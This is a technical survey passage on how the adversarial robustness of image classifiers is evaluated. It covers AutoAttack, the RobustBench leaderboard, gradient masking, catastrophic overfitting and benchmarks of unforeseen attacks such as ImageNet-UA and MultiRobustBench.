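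Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, proposed AutoAttack, a suite of attacks that anyone could run on any defence without choosing settings. They had noticed that even designers who tried to follow the 2019 checklist could test their defences poorly, and they blamed the lack of a procedure that works without tuning. They presented AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences.

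### The four attacks in AutoAttack

Two of the four attacks are versions of Auto-PGD (APGD), which is PGD with an automatic step size. Ordinary PGD keeps the same step size throughout. Large steps explore the perturbation set quickly but overshoot good points, while small steps may never get far from the start. APGD begins with a step of 2ε and reviews its progress at fixed checkpoints. AutoAttack gives it 100 steps, which puts the checkpoints after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each checkpoint, APGD halves the step size if either of these is true:

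- fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss;
- the best loss so far has not improved since the last checkpoint, and APGD did not halve the step size there.

After halving its step size, APGD returns to the best image it has found. Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 networks, using cross-entropy, the usual training loss. APGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks, but the average gain was small. APGD reduced average accuracy to 54.0%, compared with 54.8% for the PGD version that most often did best.

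The choice of loss can matter much more. For a network that gives class j the score zⱼ, the cross-entropy of an image with correct label y is

CE = −z_y + log Σ exp(zⱼ).

The gradient of the cross-entropy loss shrinks towards zero as the network becomes more confident in the correct class. If the scores are 5, 3 and 1 and the first class is correct, the network gives that class a probability of 87%, and an attack has a usable gradient. Multiplying every score by 100 leaves every image's predicted label unchanged, but the other two classes now have probabilities of about 10⁻⁸⁷ or less, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient is then exactly zero, and PGD cannot move from its starting point.

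Croce and Hein's alternative is the difference of logits ratio (DLR), named after the usual term for these scores, logits:

DLR = −(z_y − largest wrong score) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎),

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. In the example, it is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5 both before and after the multiplication, because the factor of 100 cancels. The loss lies between −1 and 0 while the label is right and is positive once the label is wrong.

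AutoAttack runs its first APGD attack with cross-entropy and its second with a version of DLR that aims for one particular wrong class t:

Targeted DLR = −(z_y − z_t) / (z₍₁₎ − ½(z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)).

The denominator has to change because t could be the third-ranked class. The numerator and denominator of the original fraction would then be equal, and the loss would stay at −1 whatever the attack did. The attack tries the nine highest-scoring wrong classes in turn, which on CIFAR-10 means all of them.

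The third attack, FAB (fast adaptive boundary), looks for the smallest change that alters the label, instead of the highest loss within a fixed limit. At each step it treats the boundary between the correct class and a target class as flat near the current image. It also tries nine target classes, and succeeds if the change it finds is within ε. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients, so it can succeed where a defence masks them. It tries random changes, making up to 5,000 queries, and keeps those that bring the network closer to a mistake.

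An image counts towards the final score only if the network classifies it correctly under all four attacks. To save time, each attack runs only on the images that survived the previous attacks.

### The 2020 re-evaluation

Croce and Hein ran the suite on more than 50 networks from 35 published defences. The table shows five of their CIFAR-10 results at an L-infinity limit of about 8/255.

| Defence | Published accuracy | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
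|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation training | 68.7% | 71.4% | 37.5% | 39.0% | 66.9% | 36.5% |
| Adversarial training with extra unlabelled images | 62.5% | 61.7% | 59.5% | 60.1% | 66.6% | 59.5% |
| Keeping only the k largest outputs of each layer | 52.4% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 47.0% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
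| Neural level sets | 43.2% | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% |

Any one of the four attacks can fail badly on its own. The level-set network's scores are so large that its cross-entropy gradient is zero for almost every pixel value, and the cross-entropy attack left it with 79.7% accuracy. FAB did not change any correct predictions by the network that keeps only the k largest outputs, whereas Square Attack reduced that network's accuracy to 20.4%. On networks without random components, targeted DLR was the most dependable attack. It was always less than 12 percentage points worse than the best of the four, while the cross-entropy attack was once 89 points worse.

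For 48 of these 49 networks, AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original paper. Most of the published figures were too high by a few points, but 13 were too high by more than 10 points, and eight of those by more than 30. In the one exception, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher, and the defence's designers had run PGD from 180 starting points with 200 steps each. Croce and Hein also tested nine cases with randomised defences, averaging 20 gradients for each APGD step. Accuracy fell below the published figure in all nine, and by more than 10 points in seven.

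The results also changed the ranking of the defences. Adversarial interpolation training had the highest published score of the CIFAR-10 defences tested at 8/255, but that score was one of the most overstated, and under AutoAttack the defence did worse than the 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues. The network trained with extra unlabelled images ranked first, only three points below its published score.

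### How RobustBench admits and scores defences

RobustBench grew out of a leaderboard for AutoAttack results. It accepts a defence only if standard attacks can be expected to test it properly, and Croce and colleagues exclude three kinds:

- **Defences with zero gradients**, such as those that round pixel values. Testing them takes attacks without gradients, which are usually weaker, or an approximate gradient chosen for the defence, which is hard to standardise.
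- **Randomised defences.** Their answer to the same image can vary, so even the definition of robust accuracy changes, and the randomness makes gradients noisy.
- **Defences that run an optimisation for each image.** Computing a gradient through the optimisation is very difficult or extremely expensive.

Croce and colleagues argue that such defences, unless they come with proofs, often make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness. They accept that the exclusions may bias the leaderboard, but they prefer reliable scores to admitting every defence. The exclusions would rule out diffusion purification and many of the other defences that adaptive attacks have broken.

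Designers who want to enter a defence on the leaderboard must have a public paper and give the maintainers the trained network, which can stay private. The maintainers then run AutoAttack themselves. They may temporarily list a defence whose network they don't have, but they mark its score as unverified.

Anyone can submit a lower score from another attack. The leaderboard shows AutoAttack's figure and the lowest known figure in separate columns, and generally ranks defences by the lowest. AutoAttack also prints a warning if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished, which may indicate gradient masking. Croce and colleagues added this warning after studying a network that keeps only the k largest outputs of each layer. When they ran Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one, the network's accuracy fell from 18.5% to 7.4%.

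### The leaders in 2026

In April 2026, the network by Bartoldson and colleagues was still first on RobustBench for CIFAR-10, with 73.71% robust accuracy at a perturbation size of 8/255. Among the networks now listed, the best from 2019 scored 59.5%, the best from 2021 scored 66.6% and the best from 2023 scored 71.1%. The newest entries date from 2024. This may reflect slower progress or a loss of interest in submitting, and the leaderboard alone is not enough to determine which.

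Croce and colleagues list a network trained with a method called MIMIR first in the project's own table of downloadable ImageNet networks, whose newest entries also date from 2024. It scores 59.68% at 4/255 and 78.62% on unaltered images. The next network scores 59.56% at 4/255. On 5,000 test images, the number in the project's ImageNet example, the gap would be six images. They warn that ImageNet results vary slightly with the software version, so the order of the top two means little.

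The table also leaves out networks that nobody has submitted. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* describes AdvXL, which applies adversarial training to giant networks and web-scale image datasets, and reports record ImageNet accuracy under AutoAttack. AdvXL does not appear in the table, so the table's top entry is not necessarily the most robust ImageNet network published.

### Where other attacks go below AutoAttack

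AutoAttack has been public since 2020, so designers can run it repeatedly while they develop a defence. If they were fitting defences to it, other attacks should produce much lower scores than AutoAttack does.

The two columns on RobustBench allow a rough check of AutoAttack's figures. Of the 98 CIFAR-10 defences listed at 8/255, 82 have no figure lower than AutoAttack's, and 11 have one that is lower by 0.01 to 0.13 points. The remaining five fall by more than 0.2 points, and each either has an unusual component, such as the rule that keeps the k largest outputs, or combines several networks. The 82 may lack a lower figure only because nobody has looked hard or submitted a result.

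Three of the five add a component to an existing robust network, so their scores can be compared with that network's. A RobustBench entry for CIFAR-100, which has the same kind of pictures in 100 classes, gives a fourth comparison. In three of the rows, the added component is MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in a network's internal features. In the other row, it is a neural ODE block, a layer that transforms features by solving a differential equation.

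| Component and dataset | Network without it | With it, AutoAttack | With it, best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural ODE block, CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| MeanSparse on the top network, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse on another network, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In every row, the component appears to improve robustness when tested with AutoAttack but reduces it when tested with a better attack. For MeanSparse, the better attack was APGD with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). For the neural ODE block, testers generated adversarial images against the network without the block, then used them to attack the network with the block. MeanSparse would rank first on both leaderboards if they used only AutoAttack.

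The designers may have fitted their components to AutoAttack unintentionally, by keeping whichever of many ideas scored best. Either way, a gain of one or two points from an unusual component is weak evidence of robustness until someone has attacked that component directly.

*Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) presents a more general challenge. Many attacks try to raise the margin loss, which is the highest wrong score minus the correct score. Its gradient is the sum of two parts, one that raises the wrong score and one that lowers the correct score, and these may point in opposite directions. For example, suppose an input can move only left or right. Moving right lowers the correct score steeply at first and the wrong score gently, so the combined gradient points right, but the label is still correct at the edge of the permitted range. Moving left would have raised the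 wrong score until it overtook the correct one. Ma and colleagues call this imbalanced gradients. The gradient is neither zero nor random, so the usual checks for gradient masking do not detect the problem.

The proposed remedy, margin decomposition, is an attack that first follows only one of the loss's two parts, switching parts at each restart, and then follows the full margin. It brought accuracy more than two points lower than the best other single attack did on six of 17 adversarially trained defences. A version that combines several attacks lowered accuracy further than AutoAttack did on most of the 17.

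Those results do not undermine most leaderboard scores. The two-point gains are measured against single attacks, and AutoAttack had already exposed much of the problem. Ma and colleagues found strong imbalance in four defences, including adversarial interpolation training. AutoAttack had lowered the published scores of those four by 23 to 32 points, and RobustBench lists no figure below the AutoAttack result for any of them.

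### Where AutoAttack's figure holds

For ordinary adversarially trained networks, stronger attacks have lowered measured robust accuracy only slightly. When several designers added MultiTargeted, a PGD attack that restarts with a new target class each time, their networks' scores fell by at most 0.13 points. A newer attack, MALT, lowered the robust accuracy of the leading CIFAR-100 network on RobustBench from 42.67% to 42.66%. These small drops under different attacks suggest that AutoAttack's estimates are close to the true robust accuracy of these networks, but they do not prove it, because the attacks share many ideas.

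Researchers can prove a minimum accuracy under attack for a few networks that were trained to make their robustness verifiable. One such CIFAR-10 network has an accuracy of 32.64% under AutoAttack and a proven accuracy of 32.24%, according to RobustBench, so no attack within the perturbation limit could lower its score by more than 0.4 points. For an MNIST network trained in the same way, Croce and Hein report 93.96% under AutoAttack and a proven 93.32%. Training the CIFAR-10 network this way greatly reduced its accuracy on unaltered images, which is only 44.73%.

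### Masked gradients in TRADES

AutoAttack can also expose masking that designers miss during training. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, measured how often this happens with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training. Its loss is the sum of the ordinary loss on unaltered images and β times a measure of how much an attack changes the network's output. A higher β puts more weight on robustness.

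Li and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-100 with identical settings and different random starting weights. The accuracies of two of them were as follows.

| Test | Regular network | Unstable network |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 53.6% | 55.9% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 24.4% | 28.7% |
| Square Attack | 24.3% | 12.2% |
| AutoAttack | 20.3% | 10.4% |

A designer who compared the two networks with PGD would choose the unstable one, which is only about half as robust under AutoAttack. Square Attack accounted for most of the difference, which suggests gradient masking.

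Li and colleagues then trained ten networks for each combination of settings and counted those whose accuracy under PGD was at least eight points higher than under Square Attack. Seven of the ten networks showed this gap with β = 3 and batches of 256 images, compared with all ten at β = 1 and none at β = 6. The gap was also more common with larger learning rates and smaller batches.

During training, the unstable network sometimes classified attacked images better than unaltered ones. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that it had overfitted to the training attack, leaving gradients that other gradient attacks could not use either. Some networks later recovered without help. Li and colleagues suggest monitoring how well the attack converges and adding random noise to the training images when it stops converging.

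This case supports using a varied suite, since AutoAttack detected what PGD had missed. But 10.4% may still be too high, because Square Attack produced a much lower score than the gradient attacks, which triggers AutoAttack's warning. When this happened with the network that keeps the k largest outputs, more restarts cut the score by more than half.

### Ranking the attacks themselves

A score also depends on how well the attacks are implemented. *AttackBench* (2024) ranks attacks instead of defences. It compared more than 100 implementations in over 800 configurations and found that very few outperformed all their competitors. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) summarises the project and reports results for 102 attacks on nine CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks.

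The benchmark scores an attack in four steps:

1. Run it on a network with a fixed budget of forward and backward passes, keeping the best adversarial example found for each image.
2. Plot the network's accuracy against the size of the change.
3. At each size, take the lowest accuracy that any of the tested attacks achieved. These points form the curve of the best known result.
4. Measure the area between the two curves and convert it to a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the attack matched the best known result at every size.

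Averaging over all networks gives the attack's "optimality", and the benchmark ranks attacks separately for each norm. APGD is among the few attacks that consistently come close to the best known result. On CIFAR-10, its implementation in the software library AdvLib scores 90.9%, while the one in another library, ART, scores 26%. Cinà and colleagues say such gaps often come from small details, such as the number of restarts or the choice of loss. Other implementations crashed or mishandled labels.

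Someone who tests a defence with APGD from the wrong library could therefore greatly overstate its robust accuracy. RobustBench largely avoids this by having its maintainers run the same code on every entry. Even a score of 90.9% falls short of the best known result. The score covers image changes of many sizes, so this gap does not mean that APGD misses 9% of adversarial examples at 8/255. The best known result comes only from the attacks tested, so the gap to the true optimum could be larger.

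### The case for and against a fixed suite

The strongest argument for a fixed suite is that it exposes false claims with little effort. AutoAttack lowered eight published scores by more than 30 points without using any information about how the defences worked. A common test also lets researchers compare networks from different groups. Individual adaptive attacks are much less suited to this, because a lower score may mean either a weaker defence or a more skilful attacker.

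One objection to standard suites is that designers can tune defences to a fixed set of attacks. Some components have raised AutoAttack scores this way while lowering real robustness. Croce and colleagues respond by accepting adaptive evaluations alongside the suite, and they say they would replace AutoAttack if another standard attack consistently beat it with similar compute. But adaptive evaluations help only when someone carries them out. For a plain adversarially trained network, the AutoAttack score is probably accurate to within about a point. A defence with any new mechanism needs to be tested with an attack aimed at that mechanism before its ranking is informative.

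The other objection is that each leaderboard score covers only one norm and one perturbation limit, which would be true even if AutoAttack were perfect. *Auto-ART* lists the reliability of fixed suites as an unresolved dispute and contrasts AutoAttack with MultiRobustBench, a benchmark with nine types of attack. In an example from the RobustBench documentation by Croce and colleagues, an ordinary network that scores 0% under AutoAttack correctly classified 74.4% of 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with heavy artificial fog. Three adversarially trained networks, with AutoAttack scores between 49% and 60%, classified 38.8%, 22.0% and 31.1% correctly. Leaderboard rank would therefore have been a poor guide to choosing a network for foggy conditions, although fog is an unfavourable case and adversarial training does help on average across the common kinds of image damage.

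## Experiments that keep some attacks out of training

Leaderboards rarely record which attacks a defence's designers tried while building it. In a controlled experiment, researchers choose the attacks that the defence trains on and test it on held-out ones. Some held-out attacks use a better algorithm to search the same perturbation set as the training attack, while others make a different kind of change, such as warping the image.

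### Catastrophic overfitting

Adversarial training with projected gradient descent (PGD) takes about ten times as much computation as ordinary training. Fast adversarial training avoids most of this computation by using a single-step attack, usually a version of the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It often works well at first, but then, within one or two passes through the training data, the network's accuracy against multi-step attacks can fall to almost zero while its accuracy against FGSM stays high or rises. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting.

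In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026), Zhao, Zhang and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on FGSM attacks with random starting points. They then compared the version that had done best against PGD with the final version.

| Test | Best version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 54.7% | 80.8% |
| FGSM | 34.3% | 76.6% |
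| PGD, 10 steps | 26.0% | 0.0% |
| AutoAttack | 12.6% | 0.0% |

A designer who tested only with FGSM would choose the final version, which has no robustness. That version is also much more accurate on unaltered images, so testing ordinary accuracy would lead to the same mistake.

The collapse also happens on larger photographs. Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, report results for ImageNet networks trained on FGSM attacks at three limits. Accuracy against 50-step PGD was 38.2% at 2/255, 25.9% at 4/255 and 0.08% at 6/255. Accuracy on unaltered images was about 48.5% at both 4/255 and 6/255, so it did not reveal the collapse.

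### How the training attack stops working

FGSM moves every pixel value by the full limit, however small its gradient is. Mehouachi and Jabari link the collapse to gradients that are concentrated in a few pixel values. They measure concentration with a participation ratio, which is roughly the number of values that contribute meaningfully to the gradient g:

PR = (‖g‖₁ / ‖g‖₂)².

For an image with d values, the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the FGSM step is √(PR/d). If all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image have gradients of equal size, PR is 3,072 and the step points exactly along the gradient. If 30 values have equal gradients and the rest have gradients near zero, PR is 30, the cosine is about 0.1 and the angle is about 84 degrees. Almost all of the step then changes values that hardly affect the loss.

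In Mehouachi and Jabari's CIFAR-10 experiments, the participation ratio dropped sharply as the collapse began. They then changed the training attack so that it moved values with small gradients less, and strengthened this adjustment when the gradient was more concentrated. On ImageNet at 6/255, their network kept 19.8% accuracy against PGD, compared with 16.5% for a network trained on FGSM with random starts. This supports their explanation, but other fixes also prevent the collapse, so concentrated gradients may be a symptom of something else.

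Zhao and colleagues compare the collapse to a backdoor. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its step, so the step can carry information about that label. After the collapse, their networks classified attacked training images at least as accurately as unaltered ones, and the attacks contained patterns shared by images of the same class. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the network had learned to recognise the class from the attack itself. When they retrained collapsed networks on unaltered images, the problem went away but tended to return.

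Neither account explains why further training fails to repair the damage. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) examines this on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Pan first measured accuracy against 10-step PGD once per epoch, and it fell from 45% to 0.5% between one measurement and the next. Pan then repeated the training and saved the weights every 100 batches. Between two of these saves, accuracy against PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the directions of the training attack and PGD fell from 0.82 to 0.00.

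Pan also kept a running average of the weights, to which each new batch contributed only 0.05%. The averaged network's accuracy against PGD stayed at 44–46% throughout the collapse. Pan then moved in small steps along a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones, recomputing the training attack at each point. The training loss never varied by more than 7.5%, but accuracy against PGD fell by 69–77% of its starting value. Training adjusts the weights to reduce this loss, which was nearly flat along the line, so it had almost no tendency to move them back towards the averaged weights.

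The end state is a form of gradient masking, which a weak multi-step attack can also fail to detect. Robust accuracy on Pan's network rose to 86% under three-step PGD while 10-step PGD was breaking the network.

*SORA* (2026) groups the many proposed fixes into random starts, adaptive step sizes and regularisation, which adds a penalty to the training loss. Pan's fix runs 10-step PGD on validation images after each epoch and resets the weights to their running average if accuracy has dropped too far. Half of the CIFAR-10 runs with Pan's training loss collapsed without the reset, but none did with it. The networks trained with the reset averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100, the method scored 0.25 points higher than multi-step training and used about half the compute.

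The reset does not fix plain FGSM training, where the running average eventually drifts too. It also relies on an attack that is absent from training, because a designer who monitored only FGSM would not know when to reset the weights.

### Robust overfitting

Catastrophic overfitting differs from robust overfitting, which Rice, Wong and Kolter described in 2020. In robust overfitting, a network trained on a multi-step attack keeps improving on attacked versions of its training images, while its robust accuracy on new images declines. The network has overfitted to the training images, and the decline appears even when training and testing use the same attack. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) contrasts this gradual decline with the sudden fall to near zero in catastrophic overfitting.

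Preventing a sudden collapse in robustness does not prevent a gradual decline. The networks that Mehouachi and Jabari trained with their modified attack never collapsed over 200 epochs, but they gradually lost robustness on new images.

Robust overfitting is less likely to make a published score misleading. Researchers normally report robust accuracy on new images, so the score already reflects the drop caused by overfitting. The main risk comes from stopping training when robust accuracy peaks. If designers use the test images to choose that point, the reported score will be somewhat too high. They can avoid this by using a separate set of validation images, as Pan did.

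### Transfer between types of change

Robustness to one kind of change may help against another, have no effect or do harm. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, tested this on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. They trained each network against one type of attack up to a chosen size, then tested every network against 32 attacks, which covered five types at six or seven sizes each. The types were L-infinity, L2, L1, changes to the image's JPEG-compressed form, and elastic deformations, which warp the image.

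Training on elastic deformations transferred poorly. When Kang and colleagues allowed larger warps in training, the networks generally resisted large warps better and everything else worse. L2 training transferred better than L-infinity training. Networks trained on L2 attacks were slightly less accurate against L-infinity attacks but more accurate against the other four types.

Such comparisons depend heavily on the attack sizes chosen. Almost any network resists a very weak attack, so robustness appears to transfer, and a very strong attack can make all networks look equally bad. Kang and colleagues therefore tested each type of attack over a range of sizes. At the smallest size, a network trained on the attack should be about as accurate against it as an ordinary network is on unaltered images. At the largest, the attack should substantially reduce the accuracy even of networks trained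 on it, or make the images confusing to people.

### Scoring robustness to unforeseen attacks

The same researchers turned this approach into a benchmark called ImageNet-UA in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019). They argue that defenders cannot expect attackers to stick to known methods. Online advertisers, for example, have altered the pixels of their adverts to get past ad blockers trained on older adverts.

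Kang and colleagues trained 48 networks and tested them against eight attacks. Two were the usual L-infinity and L2 attacks, which designers may use in training. The other six, held out of training, were L1, elastic, JPEG, and simulated fog, snow and Gabor noise (a pattern of short stripes). The simulated weather is optimised to cause mistakes. The snow attack, for instance, adjusts the direction of the snowfall and the intensity of the flakes, and light snow optimised this way did more harm than heavy random snow.

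A network's score against attack A is its Unforeseen Attack Robustness (UAR). It compares the network with others that trained on A:

UAR(A) = 100 × Σ Acc(A, εₖ) / Σ ATA(A, εₖ).

Both sums run over six attack sizes. Acc is the network's accuracy under the attack, and ATA is the best accuracy that any of the reference networks trained on A achieved at that size. For the L-infinity attack, the sizes are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 on the scale from 0 to 255, and the ATA values are 84.6, 82.1, 76.2, 66.9, 40.1 and 12.9, which add up to 362.8. Suppose that a new network scores 80, 76, 68, 50, 20 and 4. These add up to 298, so its UAR is

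100 × 298 / 362.8 ≈ 82.

Even a network trained on the attack usually scores below 100, because ATA uses the best of several networks at each size. The overall measure, mUAR, is the mean UAR over the six held-out attacks.

The table shows some of the results. The L2 limits look large because L2 distance combines the changes to all 150,528 pixel values. A limit of 2,400 would let an attacker change every value by about 6.

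| Training attack and limit | Accuracy on unaltered images | UAR, L-infinity | UAR, L2 | mUAR, held-out attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| L-infinity, 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| L-infinity, 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
| L-infinity, 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| L-infinity, 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| L2, 1,200 | 82.3% | 72.9 | 82.0 | 46.8 |
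| L2, 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |

Raising the L-infinity training limit from 4 to 16 increased the score on that attack from 72.1 to 89.1 but lowered the mean score on the held-out attacks from 42.3 to 37.5. Someone who tested only with L-infinity attacks would have seen only the improvement. This is the clearest sign in the study that networks were fitted to their training attack at the expense of robustness to others.

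Lower accuracy on unaltered images could explain some of the decline, because a network that misclassifies the original image usually misclassifies the attacked one too. But it cannot explain all of the decline, since the network trained on L2 attacks with a limit of 2,400 had an mUAR 13 points higher than the L-infinity network with a limit of 16, despite being only slightly more accurate on unaltered images.

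Some robustness does transfer. L2 training raised mUAR from 14.0 to 50.7, with large gains against every held-out attack except fog. Some of these attacks, such as snow and elastic deformation, look nothing like an L2 change. However, for each held-out attack, the best network trained on that attack had a UAR above 80, so the L2 network was still far behind those networks.

### The 2023 revision of ImageNet-UA

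In 2023, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues revised the benchmark, enlarging it to 19 attacks, 18 of them new. The main score became the plain average accuracy under eight core attacks at medium strength, on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Some of the core attacks overlay wood grain or coloured polygons on the image. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that designers tune their defences on the other 11 attacks, so that the core attacks stay held out.

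An ordinary ResNet-50, a widely used image network, scored 1.6%. L-infinity training at 8/255 raised this to 10.0%, and L2 training to 13.9%. Both lowered accuracy on unaltered images by at least 20 points. The revision therefore confirms the earlier ranking of the two norms, but the absolute scores are low.

The new score rose steadily from 6.4% to 10.0% as the L-infinity training limit increased from 2/255 to 8/255. This is consistent with the earlier study, where the decline began only above 8/255.

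Some networks without any adversarial training did better against the eight core attacks than the adversarially trained ResNet-50. ConvNeXt-V2-large, a newer and larger network, averaged 19.2% accuracy against them, compared with 10.0% for the ResNet-50. Against L-infinity attacks at 4/255, ConvNeXt-V2-large had 0.0% accuracy and the ResNet-50 had 38.9%. Ranking networks by L-infinity robustness can therefore put them in the wrong order for other attacks. The comparison does not show that adversarial training is useless, because the two networks also differ in size, design and training data.

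### MultiRobustBench

An average over held-out attacks can hide complete failure against one of them. A network that scores 60% against five attacks and 0% against a sixth averages 50%, but an attacker who knows about the weakness will use the sixth. Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, therefore score the average and the worst case separately. They describe the problem as a game:

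1. The rules fix the set K of attacks that may occur in testing, and a knowledge set of attacks that the designer may use.
2. The designer trains a network with information from the knowledge set only.
3. The designer wins if the network's error on K is at most a stated multiple of the lowest error that any network of the permitted kind could achieve.

If the knowledge set equals K, the designer has full knowledge, as when researchers train and test with the same attack. If the two sets overlap only partly, the designer has partial knowledge. If they don't overlap, the designer has no knowledge. Dai and colleagues consider partial knowledge the most realistic case, because attackers can use known attacks as well as new ones.

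The benchmark's main score is the competitiveness ratio. For a network h and an attack P, it is

CR = 100 × acc(h, P) / acc*(P),

where acc* stands for the best accuracy achievable against P. Nobody knows this value, so Dai and colleagues approximate it with small networks trained on P alone. If such a specialist has 60% accuracy and the tested network has 45%, the ratio is 75. One leaderboard ranks networks by their average ratio over all the attacks and the other by their lowest.

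Dai and colleagues tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 networks against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each, or 180 attacks in total. No network had trained on all nine types. The types were attacks limited by each of the three norms, colour shifts, small shifts in pixel positions, elastic deformations, two JPEG attacks and an attack limited by an estimate of perceptual distance.

The best average ratio was 67.76, but the best worst-case ratio was 3.30. No specialist can exceed 100% accuracy, so a ratio of 3.30 means that the tested network's accuracy was at most 3.3%. Random guessing among ten classes would get about 10%, so by this measure all 16 networks did worse than chance in the worst case.

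Taking the lowest of 180 results is a harsh test, and the strongest attacks influence it heavily. But an attack that defeats every network, including the specialists, does not by itself lower the ratio, because the ratio compares the tested network with a specialist at the same strength. The low ratios suggest that there are attacks networks can partly learn to resist, but that these networks had not. The test is too lenient in one respect, because it does not take the worst result for each image.

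Warping attacks were generally the hardest to resist. Averaged over attack strengths, the best ratio was 38.48 for elastic deformations and 50.35 for shifts in pixel positions. When Dai and colleagues trained networks on perceptually limited attacks for more epochs, the average ratio rose but the worst-case ratio fell. Elastic deformations were the only attack type for which longer training worsened the worst-case result.

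The average leaderboard again supports L2 training. A network trained only on L2 attacks, with a million extra synthetic images, came second with a ratio of 65.44, although its training covered less than 3% of the attacks. In a separate experiment, extra synthetic images also raised the average ratio but left the worst case about the same.

### Training for several or unknown attacks

The simplest response is to train on more attacks. Kang and colleagues trained networks on L-infinity and L2 attacks together, using whichever did more damage to each image. This took twice as much computation as L2 training and raised the best mUAR only from 50.7 to 50.9. Other combinations did worse than training on one attack. Training on elastic deformations alone gave a UAR of 81 against them, but adding L-infinity attacks at the same elastic limit lowered it to 65. Tramèr and Boneh's trade-off theorem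 makes such losses unsurprising, although Croce and Hein's fine-tuning, which takes little computation, shows that some combinations of norms cause only small losses.

A more elaborate kind of joint training ranks first on MultiRobustBench's average leaderboard. It trains a second network to generate noise that helps the first learn to resist L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks together. With extra data, it kept 88.9% accuracy on unaltered images. Kaufmann and colleagues report that this method raised the CIFAR-10 version of their score from 21.4% to 51.1%. The 21.4% baseline looks too low, because elsewhere they give scores of 41.5% and 45.8% for networks of the same design trained on a single norm. The gain over the better of those would be about five points.

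Perceptual adversarial training instead tries to cover every change that people would overlook. It limits attacks using an estimate of how different two images look to a person, computed from the internal features of an image network. On 100 ImageNet classes, Kaufmann and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 26.2% against the core attacks, compared with 22.6% for the best network trained on a norm. Adding variation regularisation, which penalises large differences between a network's responses to two altered versions of an image, raised the average to 29.5%. Perceptually trained networks also took the top two places on MultiRobustBench's worst-case leaderboard, but with ratios of only 3.30 and 3.04. Their accuracy on unaltered images was about 72%, compared with 92% for the L2 network that ranked second for average performance.

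Ordinary data augmentation can help without this loss. PixMix, which mixes training images with other pictures, scored only 15.0% on the CIFAR-10 version of the 2023 benchmark when used alone. Adding it to L-infinity training at 4/255 raised the score from 37.3% to 45.1% and accuracy on unaltered images from 89.3% to 91.4%. Kang and colleagues had earlier found that AugMix, which combines random alterations of a training image, raised an ordinary network's mUAR from 13.2 to 23.2 and slightly improved its accuracy on unaltered images. Neither method requires knowledge of the held-out attacks, but both leave most of the weakness in place.

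*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* proposes updating a model as new attacks appear instead of trying to make it resist every attack in advance. A higher error is allowed for a grace period after a new attack appears, but the defender must reduce it before the period ends. The initial training lasts 100 epochs and each update only 10, so updating is much faster than retraining from scratch.

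The paper's penalty on movements of the class scores, meant to preserve robustness to old attacks, follows from a bound. The gap between a network's losses under two attacks is at most

M × average over images of [D₁(x) + D₂(x)] + a sampling error,

where D₁(x) and D₂(x) are the furthest distances that the two attacks can move the network's class scores for image x, and M depends on the loss function. The penalty raised accuracy against the worst of L2, pixel-shifting and colour attacks by 5.48 percentage points for networks that met the attacks in sequence. In separate tests of the updating stage, the gain was up to 7.85 points. Computing the penalty with a single-step attack added little to the training time.

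The theorem gives limited protection against an attack that nobody has discovered yet. The defender can penalise the distance for a known attack, but the bound also includes the distance for the unknown one, which may be large. The evidence that the penalty helps with new attacks is therefore experimental, and those experiments used only published attacks. *Position* (2024), a paper arguing for resilience to new attacks, notes that stronger variation regularisation improves robustness to unforeseen attacks but lowers accuracy on unaltered images.

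### What the held-out attacks leave untested

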